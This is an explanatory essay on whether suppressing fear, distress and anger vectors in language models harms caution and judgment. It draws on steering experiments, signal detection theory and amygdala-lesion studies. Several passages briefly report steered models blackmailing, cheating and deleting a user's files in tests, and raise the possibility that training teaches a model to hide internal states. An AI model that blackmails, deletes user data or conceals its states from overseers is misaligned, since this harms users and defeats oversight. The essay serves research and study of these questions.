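# Does suppressing fear, distress and anger in AI models weaken their caution and judgment?

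## What would be removed from a model, and how would we know that caution or judgment had suffered?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. As it processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers have found that certain directions in these activations correspond to certain concepts, including emotions. A direction that corresponds to an emotion is called an emotion vector. For example, when a model processes a passage about someone in danger, its activations tend to shift along the fear vector. In people, "negative affect" means unpleasant states such as fear, distress, anger and sadness. When applied to models, the term refers to the emotion vectors for those concepts and does not imply that a model feels anything.

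Developers have practical reasons to reduce negative affect in their models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reported that amplifying a desperation vector in one of the company's Claude models made it blackmail and cheat more often in tests. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) documented distress-like breakdowns in Google's Gemma and Gemini models that make them less reliable. A moral reason, though far less certain, is that a system with anything like distress might have a welfare of its own.

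Fear and unease help people notice danger and hold back from it, and a model that learned from human writing may use its counterparts of these states for the same purpose. Suppressing them could then weaken the model's caution, its judgment, or both. Caution is readiness to treat a situation as dangerous and to hold back, ask or refuse. Judgment is the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones and to choose well between options. A system can lose one and keep the other, and the remedies differ, so experimenters have to measure them separately. They also have to state clearly what they removed from the model.

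### How researchers extract an emotion vector

Anthropic developed its method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and others have since copied it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes the steps. For each of 171 emotions, the model writes 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The instructions forbid the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the model has to convey the feeling through what the character does, says, thinks and senses. The researchers then run the stories back through the model and record its activations. They average the activations in each story from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then average across all the stories for that emotion.

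On its own this average contains a great deal that has nothing to do with fear or anger. It also reflects the fact that the text is a story, in English, about a person. The next step removes what the emotions share. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a work on simulated legal testimony, writes out the average for an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If h₁ to h_N are the activations for the N stories about emotion e, then

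μ_e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

and the emotion vector is μ_e minus the mean of all the μ's. Take three emotions whose averages, in a space of only two numbers, are (6, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 5). Their mean is (3, 3), so the vector for the first emotion is (3, −1). *Reading Between The Lines* used 23 emotions with 125 stories each and took the activations from layer 21 of the model's 32. A different model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the stories.

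Anthropic's version adds a step. The researchers record activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, find the fewest directions that together account for half the variance, and remove those directions from the emotion vectors. The resulting vectors should reflect less of the dialogues' incidental format and topic.

To measure how strongly a passage activates the finished vector, researchers multiply the activation by the vector, number by number, and add up the products. The sum, written h·v, is the activation's reading along the vector. In one of Anthropic's checks, a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" just before the model's reply went up and the reading for "calm" went down. According to Anthropic, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion concept is relevant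 to the current text, which may belong to a character in a story, and do not track the model's own mood over time.

None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Anthropic itself states. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the vectors are not emotions even in a functional sense. In animals, an emotion reorganises processing by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and shifting motivation. The essay finds no sign of this in Claude, only learned representations of emotional concepts. If that is right, deleting a fear vector is less like curing a person of fear than the word "fear" suggests.

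How much a vector represents is also in dispute. Barenholtz repeated the decoding test with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged these over each story, without having a language model process the story. On stories that an independent replication had generated from Anthropic's prompt, the averages identified the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for uniform guessing. Being able to decode "fear" from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that they represent anything beyond vocabulary. The Tylenol check, in which the wording hardly changes, and the finding that adding a vector changes behaviour are better evidence, because word averages can't account for either.

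Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model may represent features of situations rather than emotions, such as how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a method that uses emotional stories will find directions that correlate with them. A "fear" vector would then stand in for something like "this is risky and irreversible". The two readings predict much the same results in most published experiments, but they differ about what a developer would be removing. It could be a counterpart of an emotion or part of the model's description of its circumstances, and the second sounds much harder to do without.

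### Steering, ablation and retraining

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

A positive α amplifies the emotion concept and a negative α subtracts it. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the vector and leaves the rest alone:

h' = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1.

Some experiments instead ablate chosen neurons, which means setting their values to zero. Retraining permanently changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its activations.

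Ablation sets the fear component of an activation to zero, while steering against fear can make it negative. In this example, the activation is h = (5, 0) and the fear vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reading is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Ablation subtracts 3v = (1.8, 2.4), which gives (3.2, −2.4) and a new reading of 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Steering with α = −5 subtracts 5v = (3, 4) from the original activation, which gives (2, −4) and a reading of 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.

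Ablation and steering differ more on text unrelated to fear. For example, h = (4, −3) already has a reading of 0 along v. Ablation leaves it unchanged, while steering with α = −5 turns it into (1, −7), with a reading of −5. Steering applies the same push to a message about an overdose and a request for a cake recipe, so the recipe request, which starts with a lower reading, ends up with a more negative one.

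Strongly subtracting an emotion vector, then, adds an opposite emotion as well as removing the original signal. When Anthropic subtracted the "calm" vector, for example, the model broke into capitalised outbursts rather than just becoming less calm. Similarly, a model with fear strongly subtracted may be closer to a reckless or elated model than to one that simply lacks fear, and if it then behaves badly, the elation may be the cause. Ablation, which sets the reading along the vector to zero, is cleaner but still imperfect, because zero may not be the model's ordinary resting value. If everyday text usually reads 1 along the fear vector, setting it to 0 is a mild subtraction.

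The two techniques also test different things. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) describes removing a component as a test of necessity (whether a behaviour needs that component) and adding a direction as a test of sufficiency (whether that direction is enough to produce the behaviour). The worry about suppression is a claim about necessity, that caution and judgment need fear, distress and anger. But most of the evidence on models comes from steering, and much of that from turning emotions up.

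Another weakness of steering is that any sufficiently large change to a model's activations can disturb its behavior, so results without a random-direction control deserve little weight. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), adding a sadness vector raised a model's rates of two harmful choices to 39.6% and 24.3%, but adding a random direction raised them to 35.6% and 26.7%. Without that control, the increases would have looked like an effect of sadness. Fear took neither rate above 9.9% in the same test. Sadness did have a larger effect than random directions in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, which deleted a user's files in 52.0% of trials with the sadness vector and in 11.9% to 27.5% with three random directions.

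Retraining is the method a developer would most likely use in a product, and it need not involve an emotion vector. A developer can reward calm replies over distressed ones, or train a model to imitate a steered copy of itself. But training acts on the model's output. *Gemma Needs Help* raises the possibility that a model learns to stop expressing distress while the internal state persists, and Anthropic warns that such training could teach a kind of concealment. A retrained model that sounds calm may therefore have lost its negative affect or only the outward signs of it, and a finding that its caution survived means something different in each case. To tell the two apart, researchers can measure the model's activations along the emotion vectors before and after training, as well as reading its replies.

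### Measuring caution and judgment separately

We can measure caution and judgment with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). When a model receives a mix of dangerous and safe requests and refuses some of each, refusing a dangerous request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every request produces some internal evidence of danger. Dangerous requests produce more on average, but the amounts vary within each type, forming two overlapping bell curves. The model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold, called the decision criterion.

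Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d' is 0, the system cannot tell danger from safety. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. When c is lower, the system is more cautious because it raises the alarm on less evidence.

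If a model refuses 84% of dangerous requests and 16% of safe ones, d' = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. If, after some intervention, it refuses 50% of the dangerous requests and 2.3% of the safe ones, d' is still 2 but c has risen to 1, because z(50%) = 0 and z(2.3%) ≈ −2. If it instead refuses 69% and 31%, whose z-values are about 0.5 and −0.5, d' has dropped to 1 and c is still 0.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Correct, if half the requests are dangerous |
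|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Only caution lost | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| Only judgment lost | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |

The second model would score worst of the three on a safety test made up entirely of dangerous requests, because it misses half of them. But its fault is easier to fix than the third model's. It still distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones as well as it did before, so lowering its threshold for refusal would restore the original rates, with 84% of dangerous requests caught and 16% of safe ones refused. Changing the threshold can't restore both rates in the third model, because with d' = 1 it would have to refuse half of all safe requests to catch 84% of dangerous ones.

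The distinction has long been used in practice. Factory inspectors tend to catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, so remedies meant to improve their ability to see faults would fail. Likewise, instructions about reasonable doubt change a jury's willingness to convict but not its ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

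In language models, too, readiness to refuse can change with little effect on the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different system prompts and counted their refusals of safe and unsafe requests. Response bias (c) averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in every model. The effects on discriminability (d') were much smaller and varied in direction from model to model. So a model that refuses more after a change may not have become any better at recognizing unsafe requests.

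Steering can do the same. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They found a direction in the activations that went with answering yes, steered four models along it, and trained each model to imitate its own steered copy. The models became readier to act, with no significant change in how well they told wise actions from unwise ones. (In that work "yes" means act, so a lower criterion means less caution, the reverse of the convention used here.) The direction was not an emotion vector, but the result suggests that an effect of steering fear may well be a shift in threshold, which experimenters could detect only by measuring false alarms.

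Zhou provides a real case of poor caution alongside reasonable judgment. A model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes was tested on 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. It flagged 10 of the 37 and none of the other 28. Because z of 0% is infinite, the standard correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. The rates become 10.5/38 and 0.5/29, which give d' = 1.52 and c = 1.35. The model distinguished unsafe buildings from safe ones fairly well but needed strong evidence before flagging one. Such figures are fragile in small samples, and a single false alarm would have lowered d' to about 1.2.

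Both formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that a simple yes-or-no test cannot check this. If the assumption is wrong, a pure change of threshold can look like a change in d'. The criterion also reflects any preference for one answer word. When Dong and colleagues reversed their question and asked whether using the tool was a mistake, the apparent reluctance of four of the 16 models they tested turned out to be largely a preference for the word "No". Researchers who find less caution after subtracting fear should therefore ask the model both "is this dangerous?" and "is this safe?".

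d' also covers only part of judgment, because it measures only how well a system sorts cases into two bins. Measuring how well a system chooses between several options, each with its own gains and losses, requires other tests, such as gambling tasks for people and open-ended tasks for AI agents. Refusal counts also miss some forms of caution. A model that asks a clarifying question or offers a safe alternative has been cautious, but Gupta and Tanwisuth had to score both as non-refusals when they computed d' and c.

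In at least one experiment, threat helped people see better without detectably changing their criterion, c. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that volunteers looking for a target had a sensitivity, d', of 1.66 under threat of an electric shock and 1.55 when safe. The improvement is small and concerns perception, not weighty decisions, but it means we can't assume that removing fear would reduce only caution.

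### Why more caution is not always better

A model that refused every request would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. How often it should refuse depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common dangerous requests are. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this reasoning to the body's defences. Anxiety, coughing and vomiting do little harm compared with the harm they may prevent, so a well-designed system will often trigger them when nothing is wrong, much as a good smoke detector responds to burnt toast.

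The best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of cases that are dangerous, M the cost of a missed danger and A the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm pays when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of speaking up. This happens once the evidence is more typical of danger than of safety by a factor of at least (1 − p)A / (pM). On the assumptions behind d' and c, the logarithm of that factor equals c times d', so the best criterion is

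c = ln[(1 − p)A / (pM)] / d'

Suppose d' = 2, half of all cases are dangerous, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The best c is then −1.15. A system with that setting catches 98% of dangers and raises false alarms on 56% of safe cases, which is optimal here even though it looks neurotic. Now suppose only one case in a hundred is dangerous and the harms are the same. The best c becomes +1.15, and keeping it at −1.15 would be a serious fault. An assistant that answers millions of ordinary questions is closer to the second situation, except where a single miss would be catastrophic, because M is then large enough to outweigh the rarity of danger.

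Human evidence fits the idea that a moderate level of anxiety is best. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites epidemiological findings that people who are less prone to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people who are moderately prone to it, partly because they have more accidents in early adulthood. It also estimates that around 15% of people suffer an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. The best level also depends on the environment. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* predicts that a place with many threats calls for a lower threshold for anxiety.

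Whether a shift in c helps a model depends on where it starts. When Dong and colleagues made models readier to act, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of case) rose by up to six points on benchmarks where the model had been too reluctant. Where the model had already been too ready, accuracy mostly held steady or fell by up to four points, though in one case it fell by about ten. A fall in d', by contrast, means the model is worse at telling danger from safety, which lowers its best attainable result however the two kinds of error are weighted. Evidence that suppressing negative affect lowers d' would therefore be a stronger objection than evidence that it raises c.

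### The worry as an argument

In premises, the case against suppression runs:

1. Negative affect carries signals of danger.
2. Choices depend on those signals.
3. Nothing else supplies the same information once the signals are gone.
4. Therefore removing negative affect degrades choices.

The first premise has some direct support in models. The "afraid" reading rises with a dangerous dose, and Anthropic also found that the "angry" vector activated as a model recognised the harm in a request to increase engagement among young, poorer users with high-spending habits. Peiris would describe both as the model registering a situation. The premise would still hold, because a vector that represents "risky and irreversible" carries a danger signal.

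Testing the second premise requires interventions, because a model can contain a signal without using it. Steering experiments can provide the evidence if they include random controls. In Anthropic's own tests, turning down the "nervous" vector made blackmail more frequent, which weakly suggests that the model had been relying on nervousness. But the result does not establish this, because subtracting a fixed amount may have produced an opposite state, as the arithmetic above shows.

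The third premise looks the most open to doubt, because a model could represent danger in several places or spell it out in the reasoning it writes before acting. Peiris reports a figure from Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which has an internal feature for unsafe and risky code. The emotion vectors nearest to that feature are all for unpleasant, intense emotions, but their cosine similarity to it is only about 0.13 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). Ablating any one of them would remove less than 2% of the feature's squared length. If other danger signals lie at similar angles, a model could lose much of its "fear" and keep most of its information about risk. People may have fewer other ways to recognize danger, or more, which is one reason findings about brains do not settle the question for models.

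Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the signals were about right to begin with. If a model's distress is excessive, as it seems to be in *Gemma Needs Help*, partly reducing it could improve the model's choices while still removing a real signal. The most informative experiment would cleanly ablate a negative emotion vector, then count hits and false alarms on matched dangerous and safe cases. If sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) both stayed the same, either the model never used the signal or it had a substitute. Telling these apart would require ablating the suspected substitute along with the vector.

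## Does losing fear make people and animals reckless?

Damage to the amygdala, a pair of neuron clusters deep in the temporal lobes, is the closest thing in people to ablating a fear vector in an AI model. A rare genetic disorder, Urbach-Wiethe disease, can destroy the amygdala on both sides while sparing most of the brain, and researchers have tested a few people with that damage over many years. In rats, experimenters can destroy the amygdala, temporarily silence it with a drug, or make it overactive.

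Much of the older evidence about the amygdala comes from fear conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone and follows it with an electric shock, and later the tone alone sets off defensive behaviour and bodily stress responses. According to Phelps and LeDoux (2005), circuits into and through the amygdala are essential both for storing this association and for expressing the fear. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes the amygdala as a link between the cortex, which recognises a snake on the path, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which can produce the fear response. On this account, a person who loses the amygdala will still recognise a snake, but seeing it will no longer trigger the fear response, and without that response the person will not feel afraid.

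### Patient S.M.

Feinstein and colleagues studied one woman, known as S.M., who was 44 and had damage to the amygdala on both sides. Her IQ, memory, language and perception were normal. For years she had told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, so they took her to an exotic pet shop. She went straight to the snakes and held one for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they weren't safe and could bite. She also reached for a tarantula, and someone had to stop her. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she claimed to hate and knew was dangerous, she said that curiosity had overcome her.

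At a commercial haunted house, S.M. led a group of five strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and frightened one of them by poking the actor in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but reported a lot of excitement, which she compared to riding a rollercoaster. She felt little or no fear while watching ten frightening film clips, though she said most people would probably find them scary. Other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust, as they would most people. For three months she carried an electronic diary and rated 50 emotion words when prompted at random moments. Across 156 entries, she gave "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful" the lowest possible rating every time, along with "guilty" and "ashamed". Her highest average rating was for "fearless". No healthy volunteers kept the same diary, so her ratings can't be compared with normal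 ones, but she also scored well below average on standard fear questionnaires.

S.M. could say what was dangerous but still did not hold back from it. Her case is relevant to the third premise of the argument against suppression, that nothing else supplies the information once the emotional signal is gone. She had other sources of that information, including her own stated views and the employee's warnings, but they did not stop her. Another source of information about danger protects a person only if it affects what they do.

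Feinstein and colleagues report that S.M. had behaved much the same way with a large snake she once met outdoors, so the safety of the pet shop and her trust in the people around her may not explain her behaviour there. She has also faced many real dangers. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, she nearly died in an act of domestic violence, and she has received explicit death threats. Police reports support her account. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that she has great difficulty detecting looming threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations, and that this has in all likelihood contributed to how often she has been in danger. That is plausible but hard to establish from one person's life, especially since S.M. lives in a poor area with a lot of crime and nobody has compared her record with those of her neighbours.

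It is also unclear from her case whether she lost caution, judgment or both. In the pet shop, she seemed to know which animals were risky and approached them anyway, which suggests a very high decision criterion. Difficulty detecting looming threats would instead be a loss of discrimination. These tests did not include the matched safe and dangerous situations needed to separate these possibilities.

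S.M. differed from other people in more than her lack of fear. Frightening things excited her and drew her in. Fear may normally restrain curiosity, or the brain damage may have increased her curiosity directly. How Emotions Are Made's *Patient SM*, a set of critical notes on the case, says her brain abnormalities extend to the anterior entorhinal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which both have dense connections with the amygdala. The abnormalities in these regions may account for some of her behaviour.

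Timing is a further difficulty. S.M. had not reported feeling fear since childhood, according to The Scientist's *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear*, so her brain has had decades to adapt. Early damage can also have quite different effects from late damage. The review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites infant monkeys with amygdala lesions that grimaced and screamed more than other monkeys in social encounters. According to the review, about half the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in others normally, whereas S.M. often fails to recognise it in faces. The disease itself also varies between patients. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease*, describe a 19-year-old man who has the genetic disorder but so far no significant calcification in his brain.

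### Gambling without loss aversion

In an experiment published in 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs offered S.M. and another patient with amygdala damage gambles with even odds of winning or losing money. Most people turn down a 50/50 chance of winning $20 or losing $15, even though they would gain money on average, because they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. According to Caltech, where Camerer and Adolphs worked, both patients accepted risky gambles much more often than people of similar age and education, and showed none of this loss aversion.

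A common way to write the value of such a gamble, with gain G and loss L, is

value = ½G − ½λL

where λ is the extra weight on losses. For someone with λ = 2, the $20/$15 gamble is worth 10 − 15 = −$5, so they refuse it. For someone with λ = 1, who has no loss aversion, it is worth 10 − 7.50 = +$2.50, and they accept. Anyone whose λ exceeds 20/15, or about 1.33, will refuse.

De Martino and colleagues found that the patients still responded normally to changes in a gamble's average payoff and in the spread of its outcomes. If the possible loss in the original gamble rises from $15 to $25, the average payoff falls to −$2.50, and even a person without loss aversion (λ = 1) should refuse. A 50/50 chance of winning $120 or losing $115 has the same average payoff as the original gamble, +$2.50, but its outcomes are $235 apart rather than $35. Someone who dislikes wide swings can accept the original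 gamble and refuse the larger one while giving gains and losses equal weight.

So the patients lost a specific kind of caution but kept much of the judgment that the task required. Accepting the $20/$15 gamble was arguably the better choice, since a person who refuses it 100 times gives up $250 on average. It is unclear whether the same boldness would help them outside the laboratory, because the experimenters told them the odds and the amounts. In everyday life people have to learn these, as they do in the card games that researchers give to patients with prefrontal damage.

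Two patients are a very small sample, and other evidence only partly agrees. In *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, Canessa and Motterlini (2013) note a conflict with an earlier brain-imaging experiment. In that experiment, differences in loss aversion between healthy people correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, but not in the amygdala. They also cite a supporting finding that when people deliberately regulated their emotions, both their loss aversion and their amygdala's response to losses decreased.

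In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested two patients for a related bias, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as losses rather than gains. Imaging work had linked this bias to the amygdala, yet both patients showed it to a normal degree. They still gambled more overall than the comparison group. Both pairs of patients were therefore more willing to take risks, but the second pair's normal framing bias does not fit the idea that the amygdala handles everything to do with losses.

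### Rats and a robot predator

June-Seek Choi and Jeansok Kim (2010) altered the amygdala in otherwise healthy rats and compared their behaviour, which can't be done with patients. Hungry rats left a nest to fetch a food pellet from an open area. As they came near, a robot called the "Robogator" surged forward and snapped its jaws. Rats with an intact amygdala fled to the nest, then ventured out cautiously. They were more likely to get the pellet when it lay close to the nest and far from the robot.

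*'Fearful-place' coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network* reports a later experiment with the same kind of robot. Four rats retrieved every pellet before the robot appeared, but only 3.6% of them while it was there. Their average time to reach the food rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds, then fell to 3.0 once the robot had gone.

After Choi and Kim destroyed the amygdala in rats, the animals ran straight for food placed near the robot and barely flinched when it lunged, according to the University of Washington, where Kim works. Muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, had the same effect. This helps with the problem of timing in S.M.'s case, because if a rat grows up with a working amygdala and a drug silences it for an hour, the brain has no time to reorganise. When the researchers instead used the drug bicuculline to increase activity in the amygdala, the rats were too afraid to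 fetch a pellet at a safe distance from the robot.

Turning the amygdala down made the rats too bold for the threat, and turning it up made them too cautious. That looks like a shift in the criterion, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of discrimination as well. A rat that runs for every pellet has hit and false-alarm rates close to zero, whether it ignores the difference between a near robot and a distant one or no longer notices it.

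The robot also never ate any rats, so ignoring it was the best way to get food in this arena. The fearless rats got more food, and their behaviour would have been reckless only around real predators.

How the amygdala does this is less settled than the behaviour. *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision*, a critique of the field, disputes the obvious explanation that neurons in the amygdala signal the threat and silencing them removes the signal. Later recordings from single neurons in the basolateral amygdala during the robot task did not fit this explanation, but newer recordings fit it better. In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let rats choose between a preferred reward site and a standard one, and found that they moved to the safer option under threat. Neurons in the basolateral amygdala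 responded mainly to the robot, while neurons in the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal area, also reflected the value of the reward. After an attack, information flowed more from the amygdala to the cortex. In these rats, the amygdala seems to supply a danger signal that another region weighs against the food, although recordings alone can't show that the choice depends on this signal.

Human tests that set a reward against a threat also suggest that caution is at least partly a collection of abilities that brain damage can affect separately. Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017), in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior*, found that people with amygdala damage behaved less anxiously on a test that is also sensitive to anti-anxiety drugs. Bach, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, separated the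 decision to approach from how vigorously people escape, and reported that the amygdala and the neighbouring hippocampus contribute differently to the two.

### Panic without an amygdala

In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and identical twin sisters who also had amygdala damage to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. The gas is harmless at that exposure but causes a feeling of suffocation. The researchers expected little reaction, because the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear. All three women panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks, and afterwards they described the sensation as completely new.

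All three patients panicked, compared with only three of the 12 people in the comparison group. If the six panics had fallen at random among the 15 people, all three patients would have panicked about 4% of the time, so the evidence that they panic more readily is modest. But they clearly can panic, which refutes any simple claim that fear requires an amygdala. The Psychologist asked whether the women mean the same thing by "fear" as other people do, and answered that S.M. uses such words appropriately in conversation.

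A study in mice suggests why the reaction might even be stronger. *The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked by CO2* reports that the amygdala promoted freezing but suppressed frantic jumping when mice were exposed to carbon dioxide. Mice without an amygdala jumped in response to the gas, but not to the smell of a predator. The amygdala may therefore partly restrain panic, in which case removing it takes away an early warning and also leaves a cruder alarm less restrained.

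Popular Science's *Researchers Scare The Crap Out Of Patients Who Supposedly Can't Feel Fear* (2013) reported that many people in the comparison group began to sweat, and their heart rates rose, just before they inhaled the gas. The women showed no such anticipatory fear. Fear beforehand matters more for caution than the panic does, because a person who becomes afraid only once they are suffocating has learned of the danger too late to avoid it.

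In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound. Both became anxious, but only one had a panic attack. She rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10, while her sister, whose scans showed identical lesions, rated hers at 0. Neither noticed any change in her heartbeat or breathing below a dose of 2 micrograms, while most healthy women did from 0.5 micrograms. Amygdala damage may therefore make people less aware of changes in their bodies, as well as less responsive to outside threats. Since genetically identical people with matching lesions can respond this differently, findings from one or two patients don't reliably predict how others will respond.

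### Which parts of caution survive

Some avoidance of danger survives without an amygdala, at least where the animal has already been harmed. In *Amygdaloid And Non-amygdaloid Fear Both Influence Avoidance Of Risky Foraging In Hungry Rats*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2014) kept rats for long periods in an enclosure where they had to enter an area with random shocks to get food. Destroying the amygdala did not abolish their fear of the area, but it did change their feeding choices. *The Risky Closed Economy* describes a version with two food levers, one near the safe nest and one at the far end of the shock area. Once the shocks began, intact rats that had preferred the far lever switched to the near one. Rats with amygdala lesions did not switch, even though they were still wary of the area.

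S.M. may have something similar. *How Emotions Are Made* mentions that she phones people for support when she is worried or afraid, as when she did not want to return to a doctor for painful treatment. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the amygdala is not necessary for experiencing or perceiving fear, and that its neurons more likely act as a sentinel for learning about threat and reward. She and Feinstein and colleagues differ over what fear is, but on either view the same person could become reluctant after being hurt and still walk up to a snake.

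Losing fear most clearly weakens the tendency to hold back from a threat that has not yet done any harm. Properly controlled rat experiments support this, and S.M.'s behavior fits it closely. The extra weight given to possible losses also seems to disappear, though this evidence comes from very few patients. Knowledge of what is dangerous, sensitivity to the size of the stakes and alarm at bodily distress can all remain. "Reckless" fairly describes S.M. in the pet shop and the rats beside the robot, but it is too strong for the gamblers, who became bolder while still paying attention to what they stood to win and lose.

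## Does losing emotional signals ruin decisions, or sometimes improve them?

The gamblers with amygdala damage knew the odds, but people mostly have to learn from experience which options end badly. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, seems to stop them from acting on what they have learned. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that patients with this damage keep their intelligence, memory, language and knowledge of social rules, but struggle to plan a working day or choose suitable friends. They lose money and social standing through decisions unlike those they made before. They also feel and show less emotion than their situation would normally produce, and Damasio, a neurologist, proposed that this blunted emotion causes the bad decisions.

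### Somatic markers

Suppose a man lends money to a persuasive acquaintance and never sees it again. On Damasio's account, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that came with the loss, perhaps a racing heart and a sinking stomach. When another persuasive acquaintance asks for a loan, he recalls facts about such loans, and at almost the same moment the link brings back the bodily state. This can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", the body changes and the brain senses the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain areas that represent the body take on the matching pattern of activity without the body having to change.

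The revived state is a somatic (bodily) marker that marks the option of lending as bad. It works as an alarm if the man notices the feeling, and can make him less likely to lend even if he doesn't. Either way, he can drop some options at once and reason carefully about the few that remain. Damasio argues that without markers, all the options look about equally good. The person then either compares them by logic alone, which is slow and may neglect past experience, or chooses on impulse.

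According to the hypothesis, people's choices depend on emotional signals that factual knowledge can't replace. The argument against suppression makes much the same claim about models. But emotional signals can be positive as well as negative. Patients who lose them stop feeling drawn to good options as well as dreading bad ones, so we can't learn from these patients what removing only the negative signals would do.

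### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to measure the problem. Players receive a $2,000 loan of play money and turn over cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to make as much as they can. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how large the penalties are, which decks have the worst ones, or that the game stops after 100 cards.

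The bad decks, A and B, pay $100 a card but carry $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The good decks, C and D, pay only $50 a card but carry $250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net gain of $250.

The bad decks look better at first. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the first ten payoffs in each deck, so readers can work out a player's running total.

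| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in the first ten cards | Five, from $150 to $350 | One of $1,250 | Five of $50 | One of $250 |
| Total after eight cards | +$150 | +$800 | +$250 | +$400 |
| Total after ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

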